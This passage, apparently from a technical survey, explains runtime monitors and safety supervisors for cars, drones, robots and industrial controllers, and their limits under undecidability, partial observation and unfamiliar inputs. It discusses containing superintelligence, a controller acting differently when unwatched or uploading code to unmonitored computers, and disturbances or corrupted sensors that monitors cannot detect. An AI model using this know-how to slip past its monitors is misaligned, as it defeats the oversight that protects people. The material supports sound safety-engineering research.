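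Insertion helps in other cases. *Edit Automata* gives the example of a San Francisco cable car, where a passenger must show a ticket but may do so before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without showing one, the monitor inserts the action of showing a ticket to the driver. If the passenger shows it again later, this does no harm because the rule treats showing a ticket twice as equivalent to showing it once.

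Suppressing and inserting actions helps a monitor enforce more only if it has time to wait or freedom to alter acceptable behaviour. Ligatti and colleagues proved in the 2003 report that if a monitor must pass on each action of a well-behaved program before considering the next, and the program could produce any sequence of actions, the monitor can still enforce only safety properties. A car's supervisor is in nearly this position, since it cannot hold back a steering command for ten seconds to see whether the command makes sense in light of later ones. Schneider's limit is therefore a good guide for fast machines, even though a fallback controller does much more than stop a program.

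Some actions cannot wait for another reason. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it, a difficulty that also arises with AI agents that write to people or make payments. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what the monitor can do about them:

| | The monitor can insert it | The monitor cannot insert it |
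|---|---|---|
| **The monitor can block it** | Opening a file | Sending an email |
| **The monitor cannot block it** | An extra delay before handling a request | The passage of time |

They class email as blockable because a monitor can refuse to send one. It just can't refuse and also obtain the reply.

Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, applied edit automata to the small computers that run pumps and other industrial machinery. They assume that malware may have taken over the controllers and be coordinating them. A separate device with no internet or USB connection sits between each controller and the plant, suppresses wrong commands, and issues correct ones if the controller fails to. Its rules come from the plant's physics, not the controller's code. The researchers tested the design with five kinds of malware on a simulated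 water-treatment plant. Their guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the sensors.

### Rules that compare several possible runs

Suppose a program that handles a secret number prints a 7. The trace alone doesn't show whether the program has leaked anything. It may print 7 whatever the secret is, which leaks nothing, or it may print the secret's last digit. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* describes secrecy as a comparison between the outputs of runs with different secret inputs.

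In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider named such rules. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, so one can check each trace by itself. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so it applies to the whole set of traces a program might produce. Their examples include secrecy and service-level agreements, which might promise a certain average response time. Ligatti and colleagues mention a rule that the cryptographic keys a program generates must be evenly spread over all possible keys. No single key can show a violation, because under an even spread every key is equally likely. Questions about runs that did not happen also include whether a lender would have treated an applicant of another race differently, and whether a controller would behave differently if nobody were watching.

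Stopping a program can itself break these rules. Schneider points out that a program capable of every possible behaviour leaks nothing, because its outputs are unrelated to the secret. Removing some of those behaviours can make the remaining outputs depend on the secret. For example, if a monitor stops the program only when the secret is odd, stopping it reveals that the secret is odd.

In practice, engineers can enforce a stricter safety property instead. For example, forbidding a program to send messages after it reads a file prevents it from sending out the file's contents, but also blocks harmless messages. Engineers can also keep the secret away from the program. Hamlen and colleagues describe a system that hides a file's existence by modifying each program before running it, so that any listing of the directory omits the file. The system doesn't need to determine whether a program would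 have reacted to the file, because the modified program can't, and programs that would have ignored the file behave as before.

An ordinary monitor could not do this by running two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and comparing them. The copies might do the same things at different speeds, so the monitor could wait indefinitely without determining whether they matched.

### Does the halting problem make monitoring impossible?

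Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) raise a more sweeping objection in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that the limits of computing itself make it impossible to fully contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

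No perfect test for harmful programs can exist, because it would solve the halting problem. For any harmless calculation, we can write a program that runs it and then opens a dangerous valve. This program does harm if and only if the calculation finishes, so deciding whether the program is harmful would also decide whether the calculation finishes. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

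The mathematics is correct, but a monitor can enforce the rule without the test. It can let the calculation run for any length of time and block the command to open the valve if that command ever comes, though this may never establish whether the program was harmful. Hamlen and colleagues note that monitors enforce undecidable rules this way, by waiting until the forbidden event is about to happen.

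Alfonseca and colleagues say that strict containment would require simulating the superintelligence's program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. The car's monitor does not simulate the network, and its worst-case braking calculation is finite. Even questions about what a program does become decidable when the questions include a time limit. For example, one can find out whether a program always halts within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps on every input it could read in that time.

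*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, says that the paper's argument does not preclude practical work on safety. The theorem also concerns a test that works on *all* programs, so it does not stop anyone from proving a particular program harmless, or from refusing to run programs that come without a proof. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule. The recipient's computer only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. The computer will reject some harmless programs because their suppliers could not prove them harmless.

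Undecidability rules out an exact test that sorts all programs into harmful and harmless before they run. It also prevents a monitor from enforcing rules about what a program will do later. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a program is using a resource that the system cannot take back. When the program signals that it has finished, the system gives the resource to another program. Ideally the monitor would block false signals, but to recognise one it would have to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. If the monitor waits until the program does use the resource again, it may be too late to stop two programs from using it at once.

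The same difficulty arises whenever a single step can start another program. Suppose a controller tries to upload code to a computer that the monitor does not watch. To judge that step exactly, the monitor would have to determine everything the code might do. It could block all such uploads, or allow only those that come with a proof of safety or go to a computer with its own monitor, but no general method can identify exactly the harmful ones.

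Waiting for the forbidden event also requires someone to specify that event in advance. The designers of a plant can name the valve, and engineers can use the laws of motion to calculate the last command that leaves a car room to brake. If a controller does harm by giving advice that people act on months later, there may be no single step that designers could have programmed a monitor to block.

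## What does a monitor miss when it sees only part of the situation?

The safety proofs assume that the monitor receives the machine's true state, but a real monitor receives only sensor readings, and several states can produce the same readings.

Suppose a car is travelling at 21.5 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its sensor, which can be wrong by up to 60 metres, measures the gap as 100 metres. If the gap really is 100 metres, the car can keep this speed for more than two and a half seconds before the supervisor has to act. If the gap is only 40 metres, the fallback controller must brake now, and the car will stop with 1.5 metres to spare. The monitor receives the same reading in both cases, so it must either raise a false alarm in the first or miss a hazard in the second. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help, because the reading does not show which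 case is real.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved an inequality that covers every possible monitor. Take a command that is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let *α* be the chance that the monitor approves it in the dangerous situation, and *β* the chance that the monitor blocks it in the safe one. Let *δ* measure how much the readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if no reading could occur in both. Then

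*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Approval depends only on the readings and any randomness in the monitor, so the chance of approval differs between the two situations by at most *δ*. If *δ* is 0, a monitor that misses 1% of the dangerous cases must block at least 99% of the safe ones. If *δ* is 0.5, it must still block at least 49%.

More readings help if the error is random. Suppose the average reading differs between the two situations by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A bound that Wan and colleagues derive for linear systems with normally distributed noise then limits *δ* to 0.05 after one reading and 0.5 after a hundred. But if the sensor is always 60 metres out, the average of a thousand readings is still 60 metres out.

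### Observability, diagnosability and undetectable disturbances

In control theory, a system is *observable* if its readings over a period of time, together with the known commands, determine its state. If a monitor reads only a car's distance from a wall, the car is observable, because successive distances give its speed. If the monitor reads only the car's speed, the car is not observable, because the monitor can calculate how far the car has travelled but not how far from the wall it started.

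A supervisor rarely needs to know the whole state. *Functional observability* requires only that the readings determine a chosen part of it, and *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) gives the exact condition for this. A radar that measures the gap to the obstacle is enough for the car's supervisor, even if the car's sensors can't determine its position on a map.

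For faults, the corresponding idea is *diagnosability*, which Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, traces to a 1995 paper by Sampath and colleagues. A system is diagnosable if a monitor can always establish that a fault has occurred within some fixed number of steps. Imagine a pump that sends a "normal" signal every second and may develop a crack that no sensor measures directly. Four of Bollig's small examples translate as follows:

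- Two seconds after a crack, the signal changes permanently to "low pressure". The fault is diagnosable, with a delay of two seconds.
- The signal stays "normal" whether or not the pump has cracked. The fault is not diagnosable.
- The signal is missing for one second when the crack appears and then returns to normal. The fault is diagnosable at once, provided the monitor notices the gap.
- The signal eventually changes to "low pressure", but there is no limit on how long this takes. The monitor will find out in the end, but nobody can promise by when.

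Bollig proves that a monitor can detect every fault within *D* steps, without false alarms, if and only if no faulty run still looks fault-free to the monitor *D* steps after the fault. Engineers can check this condition efficiently on a finite model of the system before they build anything. The check covers only faults included in the model, so it misses any that nobody thought of.

Bollig's monitors may also output "unknown" when the readings fit both a good run and a bad one. A supervisor in that position must still either leave the complex controller in charge or take over.

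A diagnosis can also come too late. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) distinguishes diagnosability from *predictability*, which requires an alarm before the fault occurs and no alarm unless a fault is bound to follow. A supervisor usually needs something between the two. It can detect a fault after it occurs, as long as the machine is still in the recoverable set. For example, a ten-second delay in diagnosing weak brakes may be harmless on an empty motorway but fatal if the car is approaching a wall.

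In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) studied disturbances, such as leaks, broken sensors and deliberate attacks, in linear systems such as simplified models of power grids and water networks. They showed that a disturbance is undetectable exactly when some undisturbed run of the system would produce the same readings. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that ordinary faults usually go unnoticed.

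A monitor detects more if it uses the laws of motion. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare *static* monitors, which check only whether the readings at one moment are consistent with each other, with *dynamic* monitors, which also check whether later readings could follow from earlier ones. If the car's reading drops from 100 metres to 40 in a tenth of a second, only a dynamic monitor would notice, because each number is plausible alone but no car could cover 60 metres in that time. Dynamic monitors may also need fewer sensors. They still cannot detect a disturbance whose effects look like normal operation throughout.

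### Assuming the worst

The simplest way to stay safe despite ambiguous readings is to work out every state that fits them and act as if the most dangerous one were true. In the car example, the supervisor would subtract 60 metres from every reading. At 21.5 metres per second, it would then brake at a reading of about 102 metres instead of 42. If the sensor were accurate, this would be nearly three seconds too early, and the car would stop about 60 metres short of every obstacle, making it impossible to park.

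With more than one variable, there may be no single worst state. If an obstacle might be on the left or the right, steering away from one possible position means steering towards the other. Wan and colleagues therefore have the monitor approve only commands that are safe in every state it cannot exclude. In this case, braking might qualify even though steering does not. If no proposed command qualifies, the fallback controller takes over, and it must also be safe in all those states. Engineers can sometimes exclude the dangerous state beforehand, for example by fencing a test track so that nothing can be within 50 metres of the car.

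Checking commands against a whole set of states also keeps repeated proposals from raising the risk of approving a dangerous command. Suppose a monitor tests each command separately and wrongly approves a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the complex controller proposes another command after each rejection, and the monitor's errors are independent, the monitor has a 40% chance of approving at least one of ten dangerous proposals and a 92% chance of approving at least one of fifty. This can happen even if the controller isn't trying to cheat. If the monitor instead fixes the set of possible states first and approves only commands that are safe in all of them, the only risk is that the true state is outside the set, and repeated proposals don't increase that risk.

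Wan and colleagues warn that engineers can easily make the set too small. If each of 13 independent measurements has a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges contain their true values only 51% of the time.

Several research groups have built this caution into safety filters. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a barrier function that allows for a learned vision system's worst error, and related the size of that error to how densely the training data cover the situation. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. A variant, *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), estimates the error bound statistically and enlarges each obstacle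 accordingly. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability over a limited period, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee but easier to justify when nobody knows the largest possible error.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) compares ways for a monitor to handle ambiguous measurements in a simulated mobile phone network. A learned program shares traffic between six cells under a Simplex-style supervisor, and an attacker may control some of the phones that supply measurements. When the readings fitted both a safe state and a dangerous one, a monitor that settled on the wrong state let the network leave its safe set at step 16. A second monitor, which took over whenever it could not settle on a single state, did so at step 5. A third took over only when the worst of the possible states crossed its threshold. It acted at step 13 and kept the load deviation within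 58% of the limit.

The third monitor is the best of these, but an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can still provoke takeovers. The network then stays safe but provides poorer service.

### Adding independent sensors

A second sensor accurate to within 5 metres would let the monitor distinguish a gap of 100 metres from one of 40, but it helps less if either sensor might be badly wrong. If one reads 100 metres and the other 40, the monitor cannot determine which is correct. A third sensor resolves the disagreement, provided that no more than one of the three is wrong.

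Al-Eryani proves a general version of this rule for linear systems with noiseless measurements. Suppose up to *q* measurement channels may be corrupt, and the monitor should not interrupt a machine that is well within its limits. Such a monitor can guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant part of the state can still be worked out after removing *any* 2*q* channels. A system with three identical sensors can tolerate one bad sensor, because removing any two leaves one.

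The number of corrupt channels a system can tolerate depends on what its safety rule covers. The simulated network, which had eight channels, could tolerate one corrupt channel if the rule covered the load on every cell, two if it covered only one cell, and three if it covered only the total load. A narrower rule is easier to monitor because fewer hidden differences affect whether it is met, but it also protects less.

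Trusted sensors can help more than extra ones. Some of the network's measurements come from counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot falsify. With three such counters, the monitor could work out the state from them alone, even if all six phone-based channels were corrupt. With only two counters, the network tolerated two corrupt channels when the counters were next to each other, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that another network might show the opposite.

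Small errors can change these counts greatly. When Al-Eryani fitted the network's model to data, an error of a fraction of a percent changed the calculated number of tolerable channels by a factor of three. A measurement might differ between two states in theory, but by so little that noise hides the difference. Engineers therefore need to know whether the sensors separate safe states from dangerous ones, and how clearly.

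Extra sensors add expense, weight and power consumption, and they help only if they fail independently. Two identical probes can ice over in the same cloud, and a second satellite receiver between the same tall buildings will probably pick up the same reflected signals.

### Probing the machine

A monitor can also act to gather evidence. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which uses readings from normal operation, from active diagnosis, which adds a test signal to expose faults. Cruising on a wet road gives a monitor little evidence of how well the car could stop, but a brief, firm press of the brakes would provide some.

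The complex controller affects how much a monitor can learn, even without deliberate tests. If the controller never opens a particular valve, the readings will not show whether the valve is stuck. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) therefore proposed designing the controller and the diagnostic system together. In runtime assurance, engineers expect to replace the complex controller freely, but a replacement that uses the machine differently might leave the monitor with less evidence.

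Probing disturbs the passengers, takes time, and may be dangerous if the suspected fault is real. It also cannot distinguish two situations that respond identically to every permitted test. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for their linear systems, test signals do not reduce the set of undetectable disturbances. The effects of separate inputs on a linear system add up, so a test adds the same response to both situations, and if they looked alike before the test, they still look alike afterwards. Test signals do expose less thorough deceptions, such as old readings played back to the monitor, because a recording does not react to the test.

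A test is more likely to reveal the wet road, because a wet road changes how the car responds to braking. The test may miss an added disturbance that looks like normal operation.

### Correcting the command or correcting the picture

Once a supervisor has worked out the worst state that fits its data, it can restrict the complex controller's commands based on that state, as a safety filter normally does. It can also pass that state to the complex controller and let the controller choose what to do. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two methods in simulated delivery-drone traffic.

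Each run had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes roughly 10 kilometres long. They cruised at 20 metres per second. Their paths were fixed, so they could avoid each other only by changing speed. Every second, a neural network on each drone chose whether the drone should slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The network had learned by trial and error in simulation, using accurate position data. Zongo and Wei counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

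They then corrupted the satellite data so that drones appeared farther apart than they were, and appeared to be moving apart when they were approaching each other. At full severity, the error could reach 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. Both filters began by calculating the worst traffic situation consistent with an assumed error. The main comparison assumed a severity of 0.7, which allows an error of 42 metres per coordinate, so the filters could treat two drones as up to 84 metres closer together than their reported positions.

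The action filter scored each situation by separation and closing speed, predicted the score one second ahead for each of the three possible commands, and chose the acceptable command closest to the network's own. It produced no measurable improvement at any assumed severity. At the most pessimistic setting and with good signals, it overrode almost every decision but still did not make the traffic safer. When closing speed had the greatest weight, the drones did worse than with no filter.

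The observation filter changed only the network's input. With an assumed severity of 0.7, Zongo and Wei recorded these near-collisions per run:

| Severity of corruption | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (good signals) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all severities tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

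On average, near-collisions fell by about 90%, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. With good signals, however, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, or from about two to about eight over the 100 runs that Zongo and Wei did for each setting. This rise could be partly chance, but it is what one would expect from excessive caution. In dense traffic, a drone that slows down because of a false alarm about one neighbour may get in the way of another.

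The filter's performance depended heavily on the assumed error severity. With an assumed severity of 0.1, the filter gave little protection once the real severity reached 0.25. With an assumed severity of 1.0, it caused more trouble when signals were good. The filter also needed correct headings, which Zongo and Wei assumed the drones could get from other sensors.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to planning. The neural network had learned to resolve encounters over many seconds, while the action filter looked only one second ahead and interrupted manoeuvres that would have worked. This is plausible, but the comparison put action filters at a disadvantage. The filter had a hand-written rule and only three commands to choose from, and the network had never trained with it. We can infer little from this result about a supervisor with a carefully calculated recoverable set and its own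 fallback manoeuvre.

The observation filter worked because the network controlling each drone had already learned to keep its distance from nearby drones. A defective or hostile controller could receive the same pessimistic observations and still fly straight at its neighbour. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the method has no standalone safety certificate, whereas action filtering can in principle provide one whatever the network does. But the action filter's near-collisions suggest that the conditions for such a guarantee did not hold in their simulation, perhaps because each drone's prediction assumed that the others would keep a constant speed.

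## Can a monitor tell when the controller has met conditions it was not trained for?

A neural network can fail even when every sensor works, because its input is unlike its training data. Engineers call such an input *out-of-distribution*. A monitor that recognised these inputs could warn before the network issued a bad command. Researchers have built many detectors to do this, but an unusual input does not always lead to an error, let alone a dangerous one.

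### Four events that are easy to confuse

In the car example, each of these events can happen without the other three.

- *The input is unusual.* The network's training images all came from summer, and it meets a pedestrian in a heavy winter coat. It may still identify the pedestrian and slow down in good time.
- *The controller's output is wrong.* In a familiar, empty car park, the network steers around a shadow that it mistakes for a kerb.
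- *The world departs from the monitor's own model.* It starts to rain on an empty road. The network's training included plenty of rain and it drives well, but the monitor still assumes dry-road braking.
- *Danger is near.* Another driver cuts in front of a network that has trained on thousands of such cases and brakes correctly.

The winter clothing example comes from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors for learned vision systems. The survey also cites work showing that an obstacle detector's errors endanger a car only at certain speeds and distances.

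Much research on novelty detection assumes that networks make their mistakes on unusual inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on image classifiers with 27 sets of unusual images. Some sets showed kinds of object absent from the training data. Others contained ordinary images that had been brightened, blurred, pixelated or deliberately altered to cause errors. The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the classifiers' errors it would have caught.

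When the unusual images showed unfamiliar objects, even a perfect novelty detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because networks also misclassify familiar images. One classifier was wrong about 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. When the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. On a real road, the detector would probably miss a larger share of errors, since unusual inputs are rarer there than in these tests, so familiar ones would account for more of the errors.

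It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as unusual. One classifier was right about 94% of ordinary images. Its accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers doubled the brightness setting, 55% when they tripled it and 38% when they quadrupled it, with no obvious boundary at any step. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many of the classifier's errors they catch, especially since the monitors best at detecting novelty were not reliably the best at detecting errors.

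### How the detectors work

Some detectors measure distance from the training data. A network's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, which engineers can treat as a point in space. The detector stores where the training images lie and flags any new image that falls too far away. One version, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the training points of each class and flags everything outside it. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

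A detector based on *reconstruction error* uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers have used this method in simulation to anticipate a self-driving car's mistakes when the weather changed. However, two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the controller may handle an image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, or struggle with one that it rebuilds well.

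*Disagreement among several models* is another warning sign. Engineers train several networks separately, and the monitor raises an alarm when their answers differ. Running them all takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to run one network several times with different random parts switched off each time. Networks with the same gaps in their training data may give the same wrong answer.

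Other detectors use *patterns of internal activity*. They might record which artificial neurons respond to the training images and flag combinations that did not occur during training. Engineers can also train a small second network to predict failure from the first network's activity, assuming that this activity does not hide signs of failure. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have not settled which layer to monitor, and that different choices work best on different data. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts where a robot's proposed action would lead, so that the monitor can estimate the risk before the robot moves.

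Most of these detectors are themselves learned. Engineers can verify that a program correctly compares a point with the edges of a box, but the point comes from a neural network and the box comes from data, so the proof does not show that inputs inside the box are safe. Autoencoders, groups of networks and failure predictors are as hard to verify as the controller, or nearly as hard, so a supervisor that relies on one contains an unverified part. Several methods also performed poorly in a 2021 comparison that Ferreira and colleagues mention, despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

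### Checking the physical model

A monitor can also check its own assumptions by comparing the machine's measured motion with the motion its model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a monitor from a safety proof. Engineers first prove that the model is safe. A theorem prover then derives a formula that tests whether two successive measurements are consistent with the model, and proves the formula correct. While the machine runs, the monitor only has to evaluate this formula. If the measurements do not fit the model, the safety proof no longer applies and the fallback controller takes over.

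Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. If the tank can hold *m* litres, now contains *x* litres, and the controller makes a new decision at least every *ε* seconds, the inflow *f* in litres per second must satisfy

*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*) / *ε*.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9, and the controller decides every 2 seconds. The monitor then blocks any inflow above 0.5 litres per second. It also checks whether the water level changes as the model predicts. If the tank contained 4 litres and the controller ordered an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, the tank should contain 5 litres two seconds later. A reading of 5.6 would mean that water was entering from somewhere else or that the sensor was wrong. The tank would be far from overflowing, but the model would no longer describe it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says this check on the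 whole model is a difference from ordinary Simplex monitors, which check the controller's decisions.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adds tolerances for sensor error and for disturbances such as wheel slip, because real measurements never fit a model exactly. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a supervisor can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but can detect a departure from the model only from the machine's physical behaviour.

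Half a second of full braking should slow the car from 20 metres per second to 17, but on a wet road it would slow only to 18. The monitor could detect that difference, but too late to stop safely if the car had waited to brake until the last point at which it could stop on a dry road. ModelPlex therefore guarantees safety only if the machine's behaviour differs from the model by no more than a known amount.

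The ModelPlex monitor is simple enough to verify, but it does not detect inputs unfamiliar to the controller. A network trained on data without snow could misread every road sign while the car's motion still fitted the monitor's equations.

### When novelty detection is learnable

A novelty detector has to recognise kinds of input it has no examples of. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when this is possible. In their setting, an algorithm receives samples of familiar data and must then sort a mixture of familiar and novel data. The task is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough samples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

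Fang and colleagues proved that detecting novel inputs is not learnable in general if familiar and novel data can overlap. The same input could then come from either source, and the best way to classify it depends on how common it is among novel data, which cannot be learned from the training samples. Even without overlap, detection can be impossible. If the training images include light rain and heavy rain, the samples alone do not determine whether moderate rain counts as familiar. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere. Their later paper *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis to a measure based only on how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above novel ones, regardless of the threshold, and again finds cases where learning is impossible.

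*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens one of these negative results and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Suppose every novel input lies more than some fixed distance *τ* from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if familiar and novel data do not overlap and the probability density of either varies smoothly enough.

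Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and standard tests often have such convenient properties. For a car trained only in summer, a fixed gap between familiar and novel scenes is a reasonable assumption for deep snow but a poor one for a road sign with a small sticker on it. No one can confirm from familiar data alone that the gap exists.

### Conformal calibration

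Most detectors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold to limit false alarms. Suppose a team records 99 successful runs of a robot, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 peaks. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five and causes a false alarm is therefore 5%.

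The argument works for any score, so it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. Even a score made of random numbers would meet the same 5% limit.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots that had learned from human demonstrations. They trained the score only on successful runs and let the threshold vary over time, because normal scores change as a task proceeds. Their detector found failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods. In some tests they changed the starting conditions. For example, a robot that had learned to fold a red towel started with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it. The robot usually failed but could still succeed, so an alarm that correctly detected the new conditions would sometimes have interrupted a run that was going to succeed.

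The 5% limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed when conditions shift, because new runs are not comparable with the recorded ones. Dim lighting might raise every score, so that most successful runs cross the threshold, while a change that lowers scores may leave failures below it. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold using successful runs from one group of tasks and then tests the detector on other tasks. The detector may still separate good runs from bad ones there, but the false alarm guarantee does not apply to those tasks.

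*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) measured how such shifts affect detectors for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its method, also called SAFECAST, extends SAFE, a conformally calibrated detector that reads the model's internal activity, by adding runs with clutter, changed objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. The real-robot tests also included new tasks and different lighting. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures detected and has a maximum of 1.

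| Setting and robot model | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Real robot, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real robot, SAFE did worse than predicting that every run would fail. That rule scores well partly because failure was common. Its score of 0.73 with π₀ implies that about 58% of those runs failed. SAFE's scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some very strict, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. SAFECAST improved every result, but with π₀ on the real robot it still scored below the rule that always predicts failure. Adding varied runs also requires the team to guess which changes the robot will encounter.

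### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones, and one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises false alarms in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe situations, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

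Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on what each intervention costs and what it prevents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping a robot and starting again is no worse than never intervening. In simplified notation it is

*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *dS* / *C*.

Here *p* is the share of runs that would fail, *d* the share of those failures that the monitor detects, *S* the average loss avoided by stopping a failing run, and *C* the loss caused by stopping a good one. With the figures above, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate breaks even when *S* is about 53 times *C*. Using the monitor is worthwhile if it prevents a fatal crash for every 53 brief slowdowns it causes, but not if each false alarm causes an emergency stop on a motorway.

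Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the formula on simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run at regular intervals and restarted from these saved states 128,340 times, either letting the robot continue or making it perform a short recovery movement first. In the main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it became worse than never intervening. A real monitor that watched for lack of progress, with a threshold aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate, had a higher cost than never intervening. The real monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of the 15 comparisons based on cost.

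These limits are strict because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. A monitor that prevented injuries could be useful even with many more false alarms. The restarts also showed that the available responses limit how useful an alarm can be. Of 66 failed runs by one robot model, 14 contained a saved point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding the recovery movement as a second option raised that number to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response met that standard at any saved point.

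### When a supervisor can ignore novelty

A supervisor that guards a physical limit, such as the car's stopping distance, may not need to detect unusual inputs. Nesti and colleagues built two such supervisors without novelty detection. One kept a pendulum within the region from which a simple controller could recover it, and the other limited a small rover's speed and how close it could get to obstacles.

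Enforcing a safety limit works in new conditions if the limit covers the relevant harm, the supervisor can measure the quantities it needs without the network, and the assumptions of the safety proof still hold. For example, the supervisor can still work when snow causes the network to make errors, but it can fail if the snow lengthens the braking distance or blocks the distance sensor.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that meets these conditions. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Emergency braking on a public road is harder. The car should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. A car that stopped for everything would be nearly useless, so the supervisor needs a learned vision system, and an unfamiliar scene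 can then mislead the supervisor as well as the controller. Zheng and colleagues want such systems to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of presenting a guess as fact.

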